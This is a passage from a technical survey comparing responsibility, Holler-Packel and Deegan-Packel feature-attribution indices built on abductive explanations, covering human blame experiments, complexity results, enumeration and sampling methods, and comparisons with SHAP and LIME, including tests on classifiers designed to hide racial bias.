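Chockler and Halpern designed their measure to distinguish an 11–0 victory from a 6–5 one, but the abductive version gives the same score in both. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, describe the voters behind a one-vote victory as "jointly sufficient and individually necessary". For these voters, contrastive responsibility is 1 because each vote is necessary, and abductive responsibility is 1/6 because all six votes are needed for sufficiency.

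The difference is clearest in simple logical rules. Suppose a classifier has n true-or-false features, all true in the instance, and outputs 1 when at least t are true and 0 otherwise. Fixing any t features guarantees the output, and changing any n − t + 1 reverses it.

| Rule | Contrastive responsibility of each feature | Abductive responsibility of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| All n must be true (AND) | 1 | 1/n |
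| At least t must be true | 1/(n − t + 1) | 1/t |
| One is enough (OR) | 1/n | 1 |

The two scores for an AND are therefore the reverse of those for an OR. The two scores agree in the 11–0 election only because t and n − t + 1 are both 6.

The rejected loan applicant has the contrastive explanations {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Credit, Bank}. Every feature belongs to a pair, so all four have a contrastive responsibility of 1/2. Purpose is as close as any other feature to making a difference, since changing it together with Age could lead to approval. Under the abductive version, Age, Credit and Bank still score 1/2, but Purpose falls to 1/3 because the only minimal set of features that includes Purpose and guarantees rejection is {Purpose, Credit, Bank}.

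The contrastive and abductive versions of responsibility differ more in the simpler loan model, where the applicant qualifies on three separate grounds. The contrastive explanations are {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, so all four features have a contrastive responsibility of 1/3. Their abductive responsibility is 1 for Credit and Bank, and 1/2 for Age and Purpose.

### The question behind each score

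Contrastive responsibility measures how close a feature is to changing the output, while abductive responsibility measures how small an abductive explanation the feature belongs to. An applicant who wants a different decision needs the contrastive version, while someone who wants to know which few facts were enough for the decision needs the abductive one.

The highest score in each version describes the whole decision. If the highest contrastive responsibility is 1/m, changing fewer than m features cannot reverse the output, as in the fault-tolerance reading. If the highest abductive responsibility is 1/m, holding fewer than m features fixed cannot guarantee the output.

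The two scores of a feature constrain each other only loosely. Suppose the smallest abductive explanation containing feature i has a members. Since i is critical, the output can change if we free i and everything outside the explanation while holding the other a − 1 members fixed. The freed features therefore contain a contrastive explanation, which must include i because otherwise the abductive explanation would not guarantee the output. This contrastive explanation has at most n − a + 1 members, so the sizes of the feature's smallest abductive and contrastive explanations add up to at most n + 1. If a feature's smallest abductive explanation contains all n features, changing that feature alone can reverse the output. In the rejected loan, where n is 4, purpose reaches the limit with sizes 3 and 2.

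The abductive version still has a causal meaning, but it concerns why the output is not guaranteed. If all the features start out free, nothing guarantees the output, and we can ask how far the freedom of feature i is responsible for that. The number k is now the smallest number of other features we must fix, without yet guaranteeing the output, so that fixing i as well guarantees it. The smallest abductive explanation containing i has k + 1 members, so the causal degree equals the abductive score. Purpose's score of 1/3 is therefore its degree of responsibility for the absence of a guarantee, not for the rejection itself.

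### Testing the causal measure on people

Psychologists have tested whether Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts how people assign responsibility. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first test in *Spreading the blame*. Their 69 participants each played ten rounds of a game with three computer players, in which everyone counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. Depending on the condition, the team won if the players' errors added up to no more than six, no player was off by more than two, or at least one player was exactly right. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

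For each participant, Gerstenberg and Lagnado calculated the correlation between the ratings and the predictions of three models. The median correlation was 0.61 for the causal measure, 0.46 for a model that gives responsibility only to players who could have changed the result on their own, and 0.42 for a model based on the size of each player's error. The causal measure fitted 52 of the 69 participants best. However, participants blamed players more for larger errors even when those errors made no difference to the result.

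The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts Chockler and Halpern's measure partly because of these findings, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites them as evidence that people judge responsibility by degrees. But the experiment tested closeness to changing the outcome, so it supports the causal measure and provides no direct evidence about the abductive index.

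It also left open a simpler explanation. All four players had the same role, so participants might have just divided responsibility among everyone who succeeded or failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this by giving players different roles. In its first experiment, 83 students read about four cooks, A to D, on a television show. The team needed successful dishes from C, from D, and from at least one of A and B. Participants rated each cook's blame for a loss on a seven-point scale.

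When all four cooks failed, A's average blame was 5.55. It fell to 4.46 if B succeeded, because A's success was then unnecessary, but barely changed, to 5.43, if C succeeded instead. Simple sharing predicts the same blame in both cases, because three cooks failed each time. The causal measure correctly predicts less blame for A when B succeeds than when C does, but it wrongly predicts more blame for A when C succeeds than when everyone fails.

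A second experiment used the same structure with 61 students and a scale from 0 to 10. A's blame did rise, from 5.75 to 6.95, when both C and D succeeded and A could have won the game alone. When only B succeeded, A still received 3.69, although both the contrastive and the abductive index would give A 0. Success by C and D would have won the game without A, and either one's failure was enough to lose it. The causal degree is 1/4, because A would have mattered if B had failed and C and D had succeeded.

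### Counting the routes

When all four cooks failed, the causal measure gave each of them 1/3, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues suspected that the number of ways a cook could have changed the outcome affected the blame. A could have changed it in only one way, if C and D had both succeeded, while C could have changed it in two, if D had succeeded together with either A or B.

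They therefore extended the measure to count every irreducible route. If a player has routes that require n₁, n₂ and so on up to nᵣ changes by others, the extended measure replaces k with

*N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nᵣ),*

and responsibility is 1/(N + 1). A player who can already change the result alone has N = 0. With one route, the formula gives the original degree. C has two routes of two changes each, so N = 1 and C's responsibility is 1/2, while A's remains 1/3.

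A third experiment tested the new measure on 40 participants recruited online. The team could succeed only if D succeeded and either C or both A and B did too. The table gives the scores when all four fail, along with the average blame on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Player | Contrastive responsibility | Abductive responsibility | Multiple-routes measure | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 19.25 |
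| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15.35 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 13.35 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 13.00 |

Participants blamed D more than C, although each was only one change away from making the difference. D also had a second, longer route to making the difference, through A and B. The abductive version also ranks D first, since D's failure guarantees the loss by itself, but it ranks C equal with A and B. Contrary to every model, C's blame fell to 11.87 when B succeeded.

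The multiple-routes measure is closely related to the weighted sums from database research. When everyone fails, each route together with the player forms a contrastive explanation, so a route of n changes corresponds to an explanation with n + 1 members. If no player can change the result alone, the measure ranks players by the sum of 1/(|C| − 1) over the contrastive explanations C that contain them. This is the Deegan-Packel formula with a weight that falls slightly faster as explanations get larger. The Deegan-Packel index over contrastive explanations gives the same order, with D at 5/6, C at 1/2, and A and B at 1/3 each. People's judgments in this experiment thus fit a score that counts explanations and gives more weight to small ones better than a score that uses only the smallest.

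### Being needed in advance

Later experiments compared AND tasks, where everyone must succeed, with OR tasks, where one success is enough. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 participants to rate one player's responsibility in both kinds of task. When everyone succeeded, participants rated the player more responsible in AND tasks, as the causal measure predicts. When everyone failed, the causal measure predicts the opposite, because any player could have won an OR task alone, but participants again rated the player more responsible in AND tasks.

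Conversely, the abductive index predicts the ratings for failure, because one failure guarantees the loss of an AND task, but it ranks the two tasks the wrong way round when everyone succeeds. Lagnado and colleagues explained the ratings by adding "criticality", how necessary a player seems before anyone acts. They gave a player full criticality if the team could not win without them, and divided it equally among players who could replace one another. Combining criticality with the causal measure raised the correlation with participants' ratings from 0.77 to 0.90.

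Players were still judged more responsible when they were closer to changing the result. In one comparison where criticality was constant, average responsibility on a 100-point scale was 48 when the player was two changes away, 58 when one change away, and at least 82 when the player could change the result alone. In another, the player was always two changes away, but average responsibility rose from 31 to 54 when the player's role was more critical.

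Committee votes show the difference between the abductive and causal scores more directly. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021), Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues asked 40 people how important one member's vote was for passing a policy in a committee of five. The table shows four of their 27 scenarios, with the scores of a member who voted in favour.

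| Votes needed | Votes in favour | Causal degree | Abductive responsibility | Rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Highest |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | Second |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | Third |
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1 | Lowest |

The causal degree ranks the members in the same order as participants did, except that it ties the top two. Participants rated the sole supporter about 22 points higher on a 100-point scale than a member of the unanimous five. The abductive index ranks those two correctly, but it ties the sole supporter with the member whose vote participants considered least important. Langenhoff and colleagues accounted for the difference between the top two by also considering the number of votes that contributed to the outcome.

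That difference has another possible explanation, because a sole supporter also votes unlike everyone else. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, collected ratings from 208 people on 170 committee votes. Responsibility ratings rose as members came closer to changing the result, but they were also higher for members who voted against the majority or their own party. A statistical model using the causal measure and criticality explained 33% of the variation in average ratings. Replacing criticality with how expected the vote was raised this to 54%. None of the three indices can reproduce such an effect, because they depend only on which sets of features are sufficient, not on how usual each feature's value is.

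## Computing the scores

The formulas for the three indices require the list of abductive explanations. With four features, one can find the list by testing all 16 sets. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so practical methods use a solver and test only a small selection of them.

### Listing explanations with a solver

Each call to the solver checks whether some input agrees with the instance on a given set of features but receives a different output from the model. The set is sufficient exactly when no such input exists. This check requires translating the model into constraints that the solver can process. Biradar and colleagues mention mixed-integer programs for neural networks and, for tree ensembles, formulas that combine logic with arithmetic.

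To list all explanations, programs combine these questions with the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) credits with making efficient enumeration possible. The usual algorithm, MARCO, comes from the analysis of contradictory constraints. The version that Yu and colleagues use repeats four steps:

1. Propose a minimal set Y that shares a feature with every abductive explanation found so far and is not yet on the list of contrastive explanations. If there is no such set, stop.
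2. Ask the solver whether changing only the features in Y can change the output.
3. If it can, record Y as a contrastive explanation.
4. If it cannot, the features outside Y form a sufficient set. Remove unnecessary features from this set one at a time, and record the abductive explanation that remains.

The explanation recorded in step 4 is always new, because it shares no feature with Y, while Y shares a feature with every earlier one. The final list is also complete. Suppose an abductive explanation S were missing when the algorithm stopped. No explanation contains another, so every recorded explanation would include a feature outside S. The features outside S would therefore contain a set that step 3 had recorded as contrastive. But that set would share no feature with S, which duality rules out.

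The table shows a run on the rejected loan application. In step 4, the run tries to remove Age first, then Purpose, Credit and Bank.

| Proposed set Y | Can changing Y change the output? | Explanation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | Abductive: {Purpose, Credit, Bank} |
| {Purpose} | No | Abductive: {Age, Bank} |
| {Bank} | No | Abductive: {Age, Credit} |
| {Age, Purpose} | Yes | Contrastive: {Age, Purpose} |
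| {Age, Credit} | Yes | Contrastive: {Age, Credit} |
| {Age, Bank} | Yes | Contrastive: {Age, Bank} |
| {Credit, Bank} | Yes | Contrastive: {Credit, Bank} |

In the first round, all four features start fixed. Age can be removed because the other three still block every approval rule, but removing any of those three as well would unblock at least one. The run takes 17 questions, seven for the proposed sets and ten for the removals. Testing every set would take 16, so the method saves questions only when there are more features.

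The algorithm can also run with the roles reversed, proposing sets that share a feature with every known contrastive explanation and testing whether they are sufficient. In either direction, each round adds one explanation to one of the two lists, so the running time depends on the length of both. One list can be exponentially longer than the other. The doubling tree, for example, has more than a million abductive explanations but only 21 contrastive ones: a pair of features for each of the 20 steps, and the single feature in the final test.

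### How hard exact scores are

All three indices are above zero for exactly the relevant features, so testing whether a score is above zero is the same problem as testing whether the feature is relevant. Complexity classes describe how hard such problems are. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check. For example, an input that matches the original on a set of features but has a different output is a certificate that the set is not sufficient.

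Relevance generally has no such simple certificate. Even given the right explanation, one must still show that no input breaks its guarantee. Problems of this form, in which some choice must work against every possible response, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Yu and colleagues note that relevance is as hard as any problem at this level for DNF classifiers, which, like the loan model, output 1 when at least one of several rules holds.

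Computing the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also requires counting. The class #P consists of problems of counting certificates. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. Researchers usually treat #P-hardness as stronger evidence of difficulty than hardness for any level of the polynomial hierarchy.

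In a 2021 paper, Biradar and colleagues proved that the Holler-Packel index is #P-complete and the Deegan-Packel index #P-hard even for weighted votes, and therefore for linear classifiers. They started from the problem of counting the ways to pick numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to half the list's total. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have a total of 6. Each number becomes the weight of a feature, an extra feature has weight 1, and the threshold is 3.5. The extra feature is critical only when the other features in the set add up to exactly 3, so it belongs to two explanations, one with the feature of weight 3 and one with the features of weights 1 and 2. Its Holler-Packel index equals the number of ways to reach half the total, so computing the index solves the counting problem.

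The Deegan-Packel case uses a version of the problem in which every solution contains the same number of items. All explanations with the extra feature then have the same size, so the feature's score is the number of these explanations divided by their size.

Listing the contrastive explanations, which are often fewer, does not in general avoid the difficulty of counting the abductive ones. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) shows that computing FFA, the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature, is #P-hard even given the complete list of contrastive explanations, and even if all of them are pairs of features.

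The loan example shows why. Its four contrastive explanations are all pairs. Suppose we could compute FFA but did not know how many abductive explanations there were. We add a fifth feature that forms a contrastive pair with each of the original four. An abductive explanation without the new feature must contain all four original ones, so there is only one such explanation. Every other explanation consists of the new feature and one of the loan's three original explanations. The new feature's FFA is therefore 3/4. With N original explanations it would be N/(N + 1), so we could work out N from the FFA. Finding N is the same as counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph, which is #P-complete, so computing FFA is at least as hard.

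The published proof uses a different construction, which miscounts in some cases. For example, when the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, there are two abductive explanations, {2} and {1, 3}, but the published formula gives four when starting from feature 1. The argument with the extra feature shows that the theorem is still correct.

### Finding responsibility without the full list

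The responsibility index needs much less information. A feature's score is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient set in which the feature is critical, so one can search for that set directly.

The linear classifier with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a threshold of 51 illustrates the search. The feature with weight 20 is critical when the other features in the set add up to at least 31 but less than 51. The feature with weight 35 meets this condition on its own, so k is 2. For a feature with weight 15, the others must add up to at least 36 but less than 51. No single feature has a weight in that range, but 35 and 15 add up to 50, so k is 3.

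In other models, the contrastive explanations can guide the search. In the loan example, {Age, Purpose} is the only contrastive explanation that contains Purpose. Purpose can be critical only in a set that leaves out Age, because Age would otherwise cover that pair. The set must then contain Credit and Bank to cover {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. This gives {Purpose, Credit, Bank} and a score of 1/3, without the need to list the abductive explanations.

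One general method is to test whether the feature is critical in some sufficient set of at most k features, and to find the smallest such k by binary search. Ten tests are enough for 784 pixels, but each test can be very hard. In the example built from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the extra feature scores above zero only because some of the numbers add up to half the total. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of numbers has such a subset is NP-hard, so computing responsibility is NP-hard even for linear classifiers.

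Finding the smallest explanation of the whole decision is a different problem. It is easy for a weighted vote, where one can add features from heaviest to lightest until their total weight reaches the threshold. In the example, this selects the features with weights 35 and 20, which each score 1/2. It does not give the score of the features with weight 15.

Decision trees are difficult for the opposite reason. Their contrastive explanations are easy to list, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) notes that relevance can be read directly from the list. But finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard, and the highest responsibility score gives its size, so computing all the scores is hard too.

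Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, suggest that MARCO propose a smallest available set each time instead of any minimal one. This change makes MARCO better suited to computing responsibility. Later rounds only add restrictions, so the proposed sets never get smaller. When the algorithm targets abductive explanations, it therefore finds them in order of size, starting with a smallest one. A feature's responsibility is final as soon as the feature appears in a recorded explanation. If the current proposal has k features, any feature that has not yet appeared in an explanation can score at most 1/k.

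### What an unfinished list gives

Enumeration often has to stop early, which affects the scores differently. The table shows the scores after each of the three abductive explanations in the loan run is found. Each cell gives responsibility first and FFA second.

| Explanations found | Age | Credit | Bank | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1 | 1/3, 1 | 1/3, 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 1/2 |
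| 3 (complete) | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The responsibility estimate can only rise towards its true value, because a new explanation either provides a smaller set for a feature or changes nothing. The FFA estimate can be too high or too low. For Credit, it starts at 1, falls to 1/2, and ends at the true value of 2/3.

The raw Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also never fall as the list grows, but they may remain far below their true values. Dividing them by the number of explanations found gives a plausible-looking proportion that isn't guaranteed to be close to the true one. For the digit image with more than 482 billion explanations, a list of one million would contain about 0.0002% of them, so a feature could appear in every listed explanation and almost none of the others.

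A maze example from Cuartas Granada and colleagues shows how large the error can be. A program rejects a path of 13 moves, and the rejection has eight abductive explanations. The smallest contains only the final move, which appears in no other explanation. A run that stopped after finding only this explanation would give the final move the correct responsibility of 1 but an FFA of 100% instead of 12.5%.

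Contrastive explanations give an upper bound on a feature's responsibility score. Suppose a run has found m contrastive explanations that share no features and do not contain feature i. Any abductive explanation containing i must include at least one feature from each of them, so it has at least m + 1 features and i can score at most 1/(m + 1). If the run has also found an abductive explanation that contains i and has m + 1 features, then i's score is exactly 1/(m + 1), even if the run has not yet found every explanation.

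### Approximating formal feature attribution

Yu and colleagues approximated FFA by stopping MARCO early and calculating the proportions from the explanations found so far. They recommend targeting contrastive explanations, even though FFA depends only on abductive ones. At the start, the algorithm has little information about which features matter, so most of its proposals fail, and each failure yields an abductive explanation. In the loan run, likewise, all three abductive explanations appeared before the first contrastive one. Explanations found this way also tend to be more varied, which makes the early proportions more accurate.

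They tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each model had 25 trees of depth 3 per class. The tasks were to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, 1s from 7s, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. They reduced the images to 10 by 10 pixels, which let them list every explanation and measure the error exactly. The error is the sum of absolute differences in FFA over all 100 pixels. The table gives averages for 15 images per task.

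| Task | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 5.74 | 4.97 | 3.37 | 2.67 |
| 1 or 7 | 4.16 | 2.94 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia or normal | 5.37 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 1.64 |

An error of 5.74 is less than 0.06 per pixel on average, but the ranking of the pixels was still rough at that stage. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.49 and 0.58 after 10 seconds and between 0.80 and 0.92 after 20 minutes.

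For full images of 784 pixels, the complete lists could not be computed, so Yu and colleagues compared shorter runs with a run of two hours. After one hour, the average difference was between 2.18 and 3.10. These figures are weaker evidence than those for the small images because the two-hour run was unfinished. They show that the scores were changing slowly, but not how close they were to the exact values. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the approximation converges quickly in general.

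In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues found that targeting contrastive explanations gives better early estimates but makes the full list take much longer to compute. They therefore start with contrastive explanations and later switch to abductive ones, keeping everything found so far. The program switches when the last 50 abductive explanations are on average at least twice as large as the last 50 contrastive ones. It also switches if the newest contrastive explanation's size is within one feature of the recent average.

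The size rule reflects how long the solver takes to answer different queries. Removing a feature from a candidate abductive explanation requires a proof that no input changes the output, whereas removing one from a candidate contrastive explanation requires only an input that does, which is usually quicker to find. When contrastive explanations are small, most of the queries needed to extract them are of this quicker kind.

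The follow-up used 75 instances from the three small-image tasks and two text tasks. The text tasks were recognising sarcastic headlines and recognising tweets about real disasters. The boosted-tree models had 25 to 40 trees per class, with depths from 3 to 5.

| Target | Average time to exact FFA | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | 3,255 seconds | 2 to 29,191 |
| Contrastive explanations | 19,312 seconds | 9 to 55,952 |
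| Contrastive, then abductive | 3,510 seconds | 9 to 30,882 |

Targeting contrastive explanations gave lower errors only during about the first 4% of the time taken by the slowest of the three methods on each instance. Switching kept most of this early advantage and took only 8% longer to finish than targeting abductive explanations throughout. Exact calculation still took almost an hour on average, even though the inputs were much smaller than ordinary images.

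Targeting abductive explanations is not always fastest. Cuartas Granada and colleagues compared it with targeting contrastive explanations on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Among the runs that finished within ten minutes, targeting contrastive explanations took 24.0 seconds on average and targeting abductive ones took 21.6. The average fell to 19.4 seconds when the program first looked for every symbol that could change the result by itself. But targeting contrastive explanations worked better on the hardest cases. About 1,000 maze runs reached the time limit.

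### Sampling sets at random

In 2021, Biradar and colleagues proposed a sampling method with a mathematical guarantee. They stated it for contrastive explanations, but it works the same way for abductive ones. The method draws m sets of features at random, with all 2ⁿ sets equally likely, and checks whether each is an explanation. If it is, each feature in it receives 2 points for the Holler-Packel index, or 2 divided by the size of the explanation for the Deegan-Packel index. The estimate for a feature is its average points per draw.

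These averages estimate the indices divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Each explanation has probability 1/2ⁿ of being drawn, so it adds 2/2ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected Holler-Packel score of each of its members. All features use the same draws, so two features that belong to exactly the same explanations receive equal estimates.

Each draw gives a feature between 0 and 2 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, says that the probability of an error of ε or more for one feature is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this bound over all n features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives:

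*m ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2n/δ),*

where log is the natural logarithm. With this many draws, the estimates for all features are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of draws grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but ε applies to scores on the divided scale, which can be tiny. Suppose there are 20 features and one of them belongs to 100 explanations. Its divided Holler-Packel score is 100/2¹⁹, or about 0.00019. An estimate of zero would be within 0.001 of the true score, so ε must be much smaller than 0.001 to be useful.

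Sampling requires about 367 million draws for 95% confidence even if the error ε is as large as the score itself, which barely separates the score from zero. Reducing the error to 10% of the score requires about 37 billion draws. But 20 features have only 1,048,576 subsets, so checking every subset would be faster and give the exact answer.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of draws needed for rare events, but a closer calculation leads to the same conclusion. A random draw has about one chance in 10,500 of finding one of the feature's 100 explanations. Estimating the score within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 such finds, and therefore about four million draws, which is still almost four times the number of sets.

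To estimate responsibility, the program uses the size of the smallest drawn set in which the feature is critical. The estimate can never exceed the true score, but it may be much too low. If a feature's only explanation is a pair among 20 features, the chance of drawing exactly that pair is less than one in a million. Most drawn sets have about ten members, so the estimate would usually be far below the true score of 1/2.

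The guarantee for this estimator allows for such errors because it limits the proportion of all sets that would give a higher score, and a single pair is a negligible proportion. Removing unnecessary features from each drawn set would help considerably, since a quarter of all sets contain the pair and each of them would be reduced to that pair.

### Models with easier calculations

For naive Bayes and monotonic classifiers, polynomial-time algorithms can find an abductive explanation without a general solver. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value can move the output in only one direction. Yu and colleagues used this property to compute exact FFA in under a second per instance for logistic regression models with 13 and 16 features, which predicted whether a software change would introduce a defect. However, the number of explanations can still grow exponentially with the number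 of features.

For linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, a program can count explanations without listing them. It adds the features one by one and records only how many sets reach each possible total, because sets with the same total behave alike. If it also records the sets' sizes, it can compute the Deegan-Packel and responsibility indices. This is consistent with the #P-hardness proof, which relies on weights so large that the table of totals becomes unmanageable.

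The indices are even easier to compute for some rule-based decisions. Suppose all features are yes-or-no, every rule requires only "yes" values, and the model approves an application if any rule holds. For an approved application, the abductive explanations are the feature sets of the satisfied rules, after removing any set that contains another. All three indices can be computed directly from this list. Rejected applications can be much harder, because an explanation must block every rule, as in the loan example.

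These cases differ from the easy cases for Shapley values. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) studies indices based on the model's average output, including SHAP and a version of the Banzhaf value, and proves that computing many of them is about as hard as computing the average. Averages are easy to compute for decision trees, so SHAP scores are too, while responsibility is NP-hard. For lists of "yes" rules, averages are intractable, but the three indices are easy to compute for approved applications.

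Counting minimal sets is also easier than computing a Shapley value in databases. Bienvenu and colleagues show that weighted sums of minimal supports can be computed in polynomial time in the size of the database for any fixed union of conjunctive queries, a large class of common queries. The Shapley value of the 0-or-1 game is #P-hard even for some simple queries in this class. The weighted sums are easier because the query limits how many facts a minimal support can contain. If the query is part of the input rather than fixed, that limit is no longer constant, and the weighted sums become #P-hard too. The same approach works for a classifier if no explanation can have more than a few features. With 20 features and at most three per explanation, there are only 1,351 sets to check.

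When counting takes too long, a coarser answer may be enough. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) studies "facets", elements that belong to some explanations but not all. It deals with general logical abduction rather than classifiers, and proposes facets as a middle ground between finding one explanation and counting them all. For a classifier, the facets are the features with an FFA strictly between 0 and 1. A feature has an FFA of 1 exactly when changing it alone can change the output, which takes only one solver call to check. No single change would get the loan applicant approved, so all four features are facets.

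## What experiments show

Most published experiments compare the indices with LIME and SHAP, not with one another. They provide good evidence that scores based on abductive explanations differ from commonly used scores, but much less evidence about which of the three indices to prefer.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (2016) creates variations of the instance, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. A feature's weight in that formula is its score. SHAP (2017) approximates Shapley values based on the model's average output when some features are fixed. Neither method requires access to the model's internals.

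An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero SHAP score because SHAP's average includes inputs very different from the instance. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. For the instance (1, 1) the output is 1, and the only abductive explanation is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

| Features fixed | Average output |
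|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 1/2, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The irrelevant feature, x₂, has the only nonzero Shapley value because it affects the output when x₁ = 0.

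### Is this a fault in SHAP?

One can defend these SHAP scores as measuring how the expected output changes when feature values become known, rather than relevance. For example, someone who learns only that x₂ = 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 3/4 to 5/4. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, accept that a mismatch between the scores and relevance might not matter in itself. But they argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because its value isn't needed either to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

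Létoffé and colleagues quote a more practical defence from other researchers, who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its role in discoveries in science, engineering and business, and to the original SHAP paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Discoveries that scientists had confirmed by other means would be better evidence than citations. They would show that SHAP is often useful, but not that its scores are always reliable.

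Shapley values also depend on how the output is coded. If we replace the outputs in the example with 1 for "same as the instance" and 0 for "different", x₁ gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. This recoding does not always help. The three-feature classifier in which an irrelevant feature got a value of 1/8 already had outputs of 0 and 1.

### How often irrelevant features rank too high

Huang and Marques-Silva counted the decisions in which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant one. They calculated the values exactly, so sampling error did not affect the counts. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) to a published medical decision tree, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs (about 17%) to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.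 The figures for the trees give every combination of feature values equal weight, so they are not rates among real patients or fruit.

The count also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. One input to the medical tree describes a patient over five years old with petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), neck stiffness, seizures and a headache, but no vomiting or coma. The tree predicts the disease, and the prediction has four abductive explanations: {Petechiae}, {Age, Neck stiffness}, {Age, Vomiting} and {Age, Zone, Seizures, Headache}. Zone records whether the patient lives in an urban, peri-urban or rural area. The table compares the published Shapley values with the three indices calculated from these explanations.

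| Feature | Shapley value | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.1373 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 0.1172 | 1/2 | 3 | 5/4 |
| Neck stiffness and Vomiting, each | 0.0123 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Seizures and Headache, each | 0.0016 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Zone | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Gender | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coma | −0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This decision meets the criterion because gender is irrelevant but scores 0.0004, while zone is relevant but scores 0. Few readers would draw a wrong conclusion from so small a difference. Responsibility and the Shapley value both rank petechiae first, whereas the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices rank age first because it belongs to three of the four explanations.

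The discrepancy is much larger for another decision of the same tree. The patient has no petechiae, and this irrelevant fact has a Shapley value of −0.1428, about three times the size of the values of two relevant features. The value is negative because petechiae would have guaranteed the prediction, and their absence lowers the average output. A doctor might want to know that this fact counted against the prediction, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a reason for the prediction.

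### Classifiers with a concealed bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers designed to mislead LIME and SHAP, using a method that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020. Each classifier relied on race or gender for most real cases but behaved differently on artificial inputs like those that LIME and SHAP create. A good explanation method should therefore rank race or gender first for most real cases.

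The COMPAS data cover 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, whom the classifier labels as high or low risk. In the main tests, the classifier relied on race for inputs it treated as real and on two synthetic features for the rest. The table shows how often each feature ranked first across the 618 test cases.

| Test and feature | LIME or SHAP | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
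| LIME test: race | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| LIME test: synthetic features | 49.2% and 50.8% | 60.1% each | 15.7% each | 15.7% each |
| SHAP test: race | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SHAP test: synthetic features | 25.2% and 21.5% | 60.8% and 61.8% | 14.6% and 14.8% | 14.6% and 14.8% |

Responsibility ranks race first most often, but many of these first places are ties. In the LIME test, race tied for first with each synthetic feature in at least 52% of cases, so someone who looked only at the top rank would often have seen race alongside features that played no part in the decision.

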